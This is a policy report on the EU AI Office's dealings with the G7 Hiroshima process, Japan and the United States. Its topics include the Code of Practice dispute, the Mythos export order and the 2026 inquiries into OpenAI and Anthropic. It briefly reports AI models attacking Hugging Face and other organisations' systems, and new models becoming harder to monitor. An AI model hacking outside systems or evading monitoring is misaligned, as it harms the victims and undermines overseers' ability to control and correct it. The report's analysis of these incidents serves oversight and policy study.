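The EU's rules on incidents have gaps too. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report its models' attack on Hugging Face, but that companies may not have to report similar incidents in future. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. However, EU law does not require an independent investigation, so the authorities may depend heavily on the company's own account.

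### What the AI Office can use

The Office must take "international approaches" into account in codes of practice, so it can borrow terms and risk categories from the Hiroshima code, which would make compliance easier for companies that follow both. It can also compare the published reports with the documents it receives under the AI Act. If the two conflict, the Office has a good reason to ask the company for more information.

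The AI Office cannot punish a company for ignoring the Hiroshima code. A company also cannot use a Hiroshima report to show that it complies with EU law. The OECD states that taking part in the reporting framework is not equivalent to compliance with any other framework.

Companies can more easily reuse their EU compliance work for the G7 questionnaire than the other way round. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, two researchers at CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compare version 2.0 with the EU rules. They found that 80% of the questions concern matters that the AI Act or the EU Code of Practice covers. Of these, 58% align strongly or partially with the EU requirements, or a little under half of the whole questionnaire. A company that has prepared evidence for the AI Office can thus use it to answer much of the questionnaire, after removing anything confidential.

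### The dispute over voluntary reports

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American advocacy group, belongs to the Hiroshima process's community of partners but also criticizes the process. It welcomed the first reports but told G7 leaders in June 2025 that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". The proposals in CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* include binding rules and a duty to shut down AI systems that escape human control.

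A company can evidently take part in the Hiroshima reporting framework without making its arrangements for serious incidents clear to outside readers. The Future of Life Institute's survey *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) recorded "no information found" on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind, although Google had filed a Hiroshima report seven months earlier.

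Business at OECD (2025), which represents companies at the organisation, defends the voluntary approach. It argues that a common format makes it easier to compare how companies reduce risks and encourages governments to make their rules compatible. The framework also reaches companies and countries that EU law does not, and governments did not have to negotiate a treaty to create it.

This defence is stronger for version 2.0 than for the first reports, which were hard to compare. Even the new reports mostly show what companies are willing to claim in public, which is a poor basis for judging whether a model is safe. They still have some value, because customers, journalists and regulators can hold a company to a published claim.

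Binding rules do not entirely solve the problem. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, points out that the AI Office also has to work with definitions that companies partly wrote. Companies decide, for example, when they have tested a model enough, and they do not have to disclose this as a decision. However, unlike the OECD, the Office has the power to ask follow-up questions.

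### Japan and the Friends Group

Since 2022, a year before the Hiroshima summit, the EU and Japan have had a digital partnership that includes AI. The AI Office and Japan's AI Safety Institute also work together in the Network, including on its joint tests.

Japan has worked hardest to spread the Hiroshima process beyond the G7. In May 2024 it launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group for governments that support the process, and it later added a community of companies and other organisations. By March 2026 the Friends Group had 66 countries and regions, and the community had 38 partner organisations. Members do not have to adopt any law.

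The group held its second in-person meeting in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026, with 190 participants. Ministers came from nine countries, of which Finland was the only EU member state, according to the *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. At the meeting, the OECD announced the pilot of version 2.0, and the World Bank announced an AI academy for countries in the Global South and elsewhere.

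The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) listed voluntary projects for the following year in its action plan. The OECD, Japan and Thailand are to run workshops on the reporting framework and the OECD's AI principles. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and Microsoft will help with seminars. Japan, Singapore and Fayston Preparatory School are to study how the Hiroshima process fits with national rules. SaferAI, a European non-profit, offered a workshop on modelling large-scale risks.

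Neither the Commission nor the AI Office appears in the plan, even though the study of how different rules fit together would suit the Office well. Japan, the OECD and private organisations have taken on most of the work of promoting the Hiroshima code.

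## Cooperation and conflict with the United States

### The dialogue of 2024

The AI Office agreed to work with its American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute, at a meeting of the Trade and Technology Council in Leuven, Belgium, on 4 and 5 April 2024. The Office was less than three months old. The council, an EU-US forum created in 2021, brought together senior politicians, including the US secretary of state and two executive vice-presidents of the Commission. The leaders of the two AI bodies had already briefed each other on their work, and they committed to a "Dialogue". According to the *U.S-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024), published by the US Trade Representative, they would exchange scientific information on benchmarks, potential risks and future trends. Both governments hoped this would help keep their emerging AI rules from diverging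 too much.

The dialogue began on 11 July 2024 at the Department of Commerce in Washington. Roberto Viola opened it for DG CONNECT with Laurie Locascio, who ran the US standards agency NIST. Lucilla Sioli, who had just become the AI Office's director, then led the technical discussion with Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the American institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* lists three topics:

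- watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated content;
- government computing infrastructure;
- AI for societal good, in this case weather modelling.

These three subjects were fairly uncontroversial and did not include testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, although the April plan had mentioned risks and benchmarks. The two bodies expressed a "shared interest" in exploring watermarking tools and repeated their support for an international network of AI institutes, which met for the first time that November.

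By then Donald Trump had won the US election. Euronews (2024) obtained the minutes of a meeting that week, which recorded that it "remains to be seen" whether there was the political will to continue the Trade and Technology Council. Delegations from Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Poland and Portugal were worried about future cooperation on digital standards. In March 2025, *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump*, published by the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, described a scenario in which the new administration would ignore the Council without abolishing it.

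The Trade and Technology Council's ministers never met again after Leuven, and the last event on the European Commission's timeline is a meeting of senior officials in September 2024. The Commission's *Welcome to the Trade and Technology Council Community!* page calls the format "no longer active" and gives 30 September 2026 as the closing date of its online community. The technical dialogue seems to have ended too, since neither side appears to have announced a second session.

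In June 2025 the Department of Commerce renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a mission centred on American innovation, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* The institute stayed in the Network, where its officials can still meet those of the AI Office, although it did not take part in the July 2025 test of AI agents. The German Marshall Fund advises Europeans to talk to Americans about cybersecurity, catastrophic risk or children's safety, and to avoid the label "AI safety". It also suggests that the AI Office and the state bodies that enforce AI laws in California and New York could be good places for these talks.

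### The letter against the Code of Practice

The first direct clash was over the EU Code of Practice, which the AI Office was preparing with outside experts. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that lawmakers who had helped shape the AI Act feared the Commission would weaken parts of the rules because of lobbying by American technology companies and pressure from the Trump administration.

The US Mission to the EU, in effect the American embassy to the EU, sent the Commission a letter in April and also wrote to several European governments. Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025), in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*, reported that the mission opposed adopting the code as drafted. The mission called it "excessively burdensome", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*. It also complained that the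 draft contained elements that were not in the AI Act. This was probably its best legal point, because the code was supposed to help companies comply with the Act, not add to it.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the letter had arrived, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025). The Commission then missed its planned publication date of 2 May. An official told Euronews (2025) that the Commission had received several requests to extend the consultations.

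The letter may have contributed to the delay, but the Office had many other critics. Publishers and other rightsholders feared that the code would conflict with EU copyright law. Civil society groups and small companies complained that they had little access to the drafting. In workshops they could often do little more than vote for questions with emojis, according to a report cited by Euronews (2025).

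The US government failed to stop the code, which the Commission published later in 2025. Meta did not sign it, but its policy chief had announced this in February, before the letter. US pressure may still have softened some passages, though the companies made many of the same complaints and could have prompted the same changes.

### Platform laws and the trade deal

A second dispute, over the EU's platform laws, has involved far more money and higher-ranking politicians. The Digital Services Act sets rules for how online platforms deal with illegal content and other risks, and the Digital Markets Act limits what the most dominant technology companies may do. Neither is an AI law, and the AI Office is not their main enforcer. American complaints often treat all EU technology rules as one problem, but the two disputes have taken different courses:

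| | AI Act and EU Code of Practice | Platform laws |
|---|---|---|
| Main American complaint | Too burdensome, bad for innovation | Aimed disproportionately at US companies |
| Main channel in 2025 | Letter from the US Mission | Trade talks |
| Outcome in 2025 | The Commission published the code | The laws stayed in force |

In July 2025 von der Leyen and Trump agreed a trade deal that capped most US tariffs on European goods at 15%. The details were not published until 21 August, in the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025). Disagreement over digital rules was one reason for the delay, according to a Financial Times report cited by Brussels Signal (2025). American negotiators regarded these rules as trade barriers that belonged in the talks, but EU officials wanted to leave them out.

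The text let both sides claim some success. It mentions neither platform law (PYMNTS, *EU Tech Regs Survive, For Now, in Trade Agreement With US*, 2025), and Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that they had been "kept out of the trade talks". But both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", a phrase vague enough to cover almost any rule the US objects to, including the AI Act. CCIA (2025), an American technology industry group, welcomed this as a first step. The EU also confirmed it would not introduce network usage fees, which would make large online services pay telecoms companies for traffic. The framework is not legally binding, according to the German Marshall Fund.

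Within days of the statement, Trump threatened new tariffs on countries with digital taxes or platform rules that he considered discriminatory. In September, Šefčovič would not rule out digital rules coming up in future talks. He also neither confirmed nor denied a report that he had intervened to delay a Commission fine against Google over its advertising technology, according to Euronews (2025). The Commission fined Google that month. If the report was right, a trade commissioner had briefly delayed a penalty against an American company, and the same could happen to a fine under the AI Act.

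Some American tariff threats concern issues other than technology. In May 2026 Trump threatened a 25% tariff on European cars because the EU was taking so long to approve the trade deal, according to Brussels Signal's *Brussels urges Washington to restore 15 per cent tariff cap before summer* (2026). No American tariff threat appears to have been aimed specifically at the AI Act.

### The case for each side

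The American case against the EU's rules for advanced models starts with the cost of compliance, which falls mostly on American companies because most of the leading developers are American. The law does not single them out. Of the six major companies that signed the whole EU Code of Practice, only Mistral AI is European. Trump and other officials have made the same complaint about EU technology rules in general. Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli reported it alongside the letter of April 2025 in *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*.

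The United States also argues that new rules slow innovation and that existing law is often sufficient. On 1 September 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, launched the "Carolina Principles" at a meeting of G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The principles urge governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. Kratsios said policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-its-kind policy ...".

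Virkkunen answered him at the same meeting. *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026) reports her view that the EU regulates in advance, while the US often reaches similar protections later through the courts. She also pointed to hundreds of AI rules in American states. The Commission's basic defence is that the AI Act applies to every provider that sells in the EU, including European ones, and that people and companies are more likely to use AI if they trust it.

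Virkkunen's comparison is partly right. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, much as the EU does, although it caps fines at $1 million per violation. But Trump signed an order in December 2025 to restrict state AI laws, so these rules may not last. Stan's main American example, a large settlement between Meta and state attorneys general, concerned teenagers on social media and has little bearing on advanced models.

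Neither side has really refuted the other, because the rules can be neutral in their wording and still cost American companies the most, just as rules on luxury cars would cost Germany more than Ireland. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the risks are real, and by September 2026 American models had broken into other organisations' systems.

Trust is a separate problem. In *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech*, Scott (2026) argues that EU and US policies are converging even as political relations get worse. He thinks the turning point for European officials was Trump's attempt to take over Greenland in early 2026, which had nothing to do with technology. He writes that many policymakers admit in private that they still agree on a lot but cannot say so in public.

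### Did American pressure cause the 2026 amendments?

The Trump administration attacked EU technology rules throughout 2025, and in 2026 the EU relaxed parts of the AI Act. The timing makes it look plausible that US pressure contributed to the change.

The content of the amendments suggests otherwise. The US Mission's letter was about general-purpose models, and the amendments left the rules for those models in place. The main relief was a delay to the rules for high-risk systems, which helps some American companies but also many European manufacturers and other businesses that build AI into their products or use it to make decisions.

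European companies had also asked for such relief. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and ASML, signed an open letter calling for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* reports that members of the European Parliament also argued that products already covered by other EU laws could have lighter duties under the AI Act. At the Paris summit in February 2025, two months before the American letter, von der Leyen had promised to cut red tape.

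European demands explain the amendments better than American pressure does. If American pressure had been the main cause, the rules for general-purpose models would have been the obvious ones to weaken. American pressure may still have helped the people in Brussels who already wanted to simplify the law, and the two influences are hard to separate because large technology companies also lobbied for simplification. One critic quoted by Euronews in April 2025 blamed the Commission's "obsession" with simplification and competitiveness for "opening the door" to such lobbying.

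### The order on Mythos and Fable

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national security grounds, which cut off users in the EU. Mythos is exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software, so it is useful to people who defend computer systems but dangerous in the hands of attackers.

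Anthropic had given an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to about 200 organisations, and some of them kept access after the order. They included the American companies Dragos and Cisco, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). The same article reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was cut off, while Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'* says that the EU had still been negotiating its access.

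The Commission first responded that export controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). American officials make much the same complaint about EU technology rules.

Von der Leyen took a friendlier tone on 17 June at the G7 summit in Evian, France, with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in the audience. She said that Europe and the US used each other's technology and had connected financial systems, so both would benefit if Europeans could safely use the best models. The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The scheme would presumably let close allies use models that the US would otherwise restrict.

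The Commission also talked to Anthropic directly. It planned a meeting in San Francisco for the day after von der Leyen's speech, with ENISA officials present. ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

The AI Office played no visible part in this. Von der Leyen and the Commission's spokespeople did the public diplomacy, and ENISA was the agency that wanted to use the model. The Office could not demand access in June because its enforcement powers had not begun. There is no evidence that it later used those powers to help ENISA.

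Those powers might not have solved the problem. The Office can give orders to Anthropic but not to the US government, and a company could face an American order to keep foreigners out and a European order to let officials in. If the company withdrew the model from the EU, the Office might also have a weaker claim to inspect it. In April 2026, Calcara (2026) named the unpredictability of US policy as a barrier to closer cooperation on AI in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, and the US order two months later was a good example.

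### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office began using its new powers on 1 September 2026, when the Commission sent requests for information to more than 30 AI providers. Regnier said most of the questions were about safety and copyright. A day earlier, the Commission had brought ChatGPT's search function under the stricter part of the Digital Services Act. OpenAI is now subject to both an AI law and a platform law, which will make the two American complaints harder to separate.

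The Commission then requested information about the summer's hacking incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office considered them insufficient, as Constantin wrote in October. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety and security practices. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

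Any formal investigation could slip from December 2026 to January. In Bloomberg's report of 4 December, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information". The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research. Stanciuc reported that people familiar with the matter suggested the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. It is unclear whether this argument would succeed in court.

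The US government does not appear to have responded publicly to the possible investigations by 6 December. It would find this case harder to dismiss as protectionism than a dispute over advertising or app stores, because the companies disclosed the incidents themselves and one of the victims, Hugging Face, is American. A large fine could still cause a serious row, given how Trump has reacted to earlier fines.

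### The push for an international agreement

While the AI Office questioned companies, EU politicians sought an agreement with other governments. In September 2026 von der Leyen signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland and Norway initiated. On 21 September it had 22 signatories, including leaders from eight EU member states and from Canada, Kenya, Singapore and Australia. No one had signed for the US, China, France, the UK or Japan.

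The signatories asked for three things:

- mandatory testing before companies deploy models, and independent evaluators with enough access;
- common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents between governments;
- work through the UN towards a possible international institution that could set standards, help to verify compliance and convene states when models reach certain levels of capability.

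EU law already includes some of this. The third request goes well beyond what the AI Office can do, although such an institution would probably need evaluators with the Office's kind of experience. The call is not binding, and the signatories only asked UN members to "explore" the new institution.

In early October, Virkkunen promised to keep seeking an agreement despite American resistance. France then tried a different format. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but the US did not. The EU does not appear to have signed either.

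The American midterm elections in November gave the Commission some new hope. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, von der Leyen said work with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules, though it would take time. Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN, because incidents like the Hugging Face hack often cross borders and would probably happen again.

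The new Congress can pass AI laws if it can get them past a presidential veto, but it cannot negotiate a global pact on its own. That remains the job of the Trump administration, which in its Carolina Principles advises other governments against new AI rules. Three European organisations, two MEPs and several researchers have asked EU leaders to back a Canadian proposal for an international "Technology Stability Board" for AI. They also want the Commission to enforce the AI Act fully against the companies it is already questioning, with fines and market bans if necessary.
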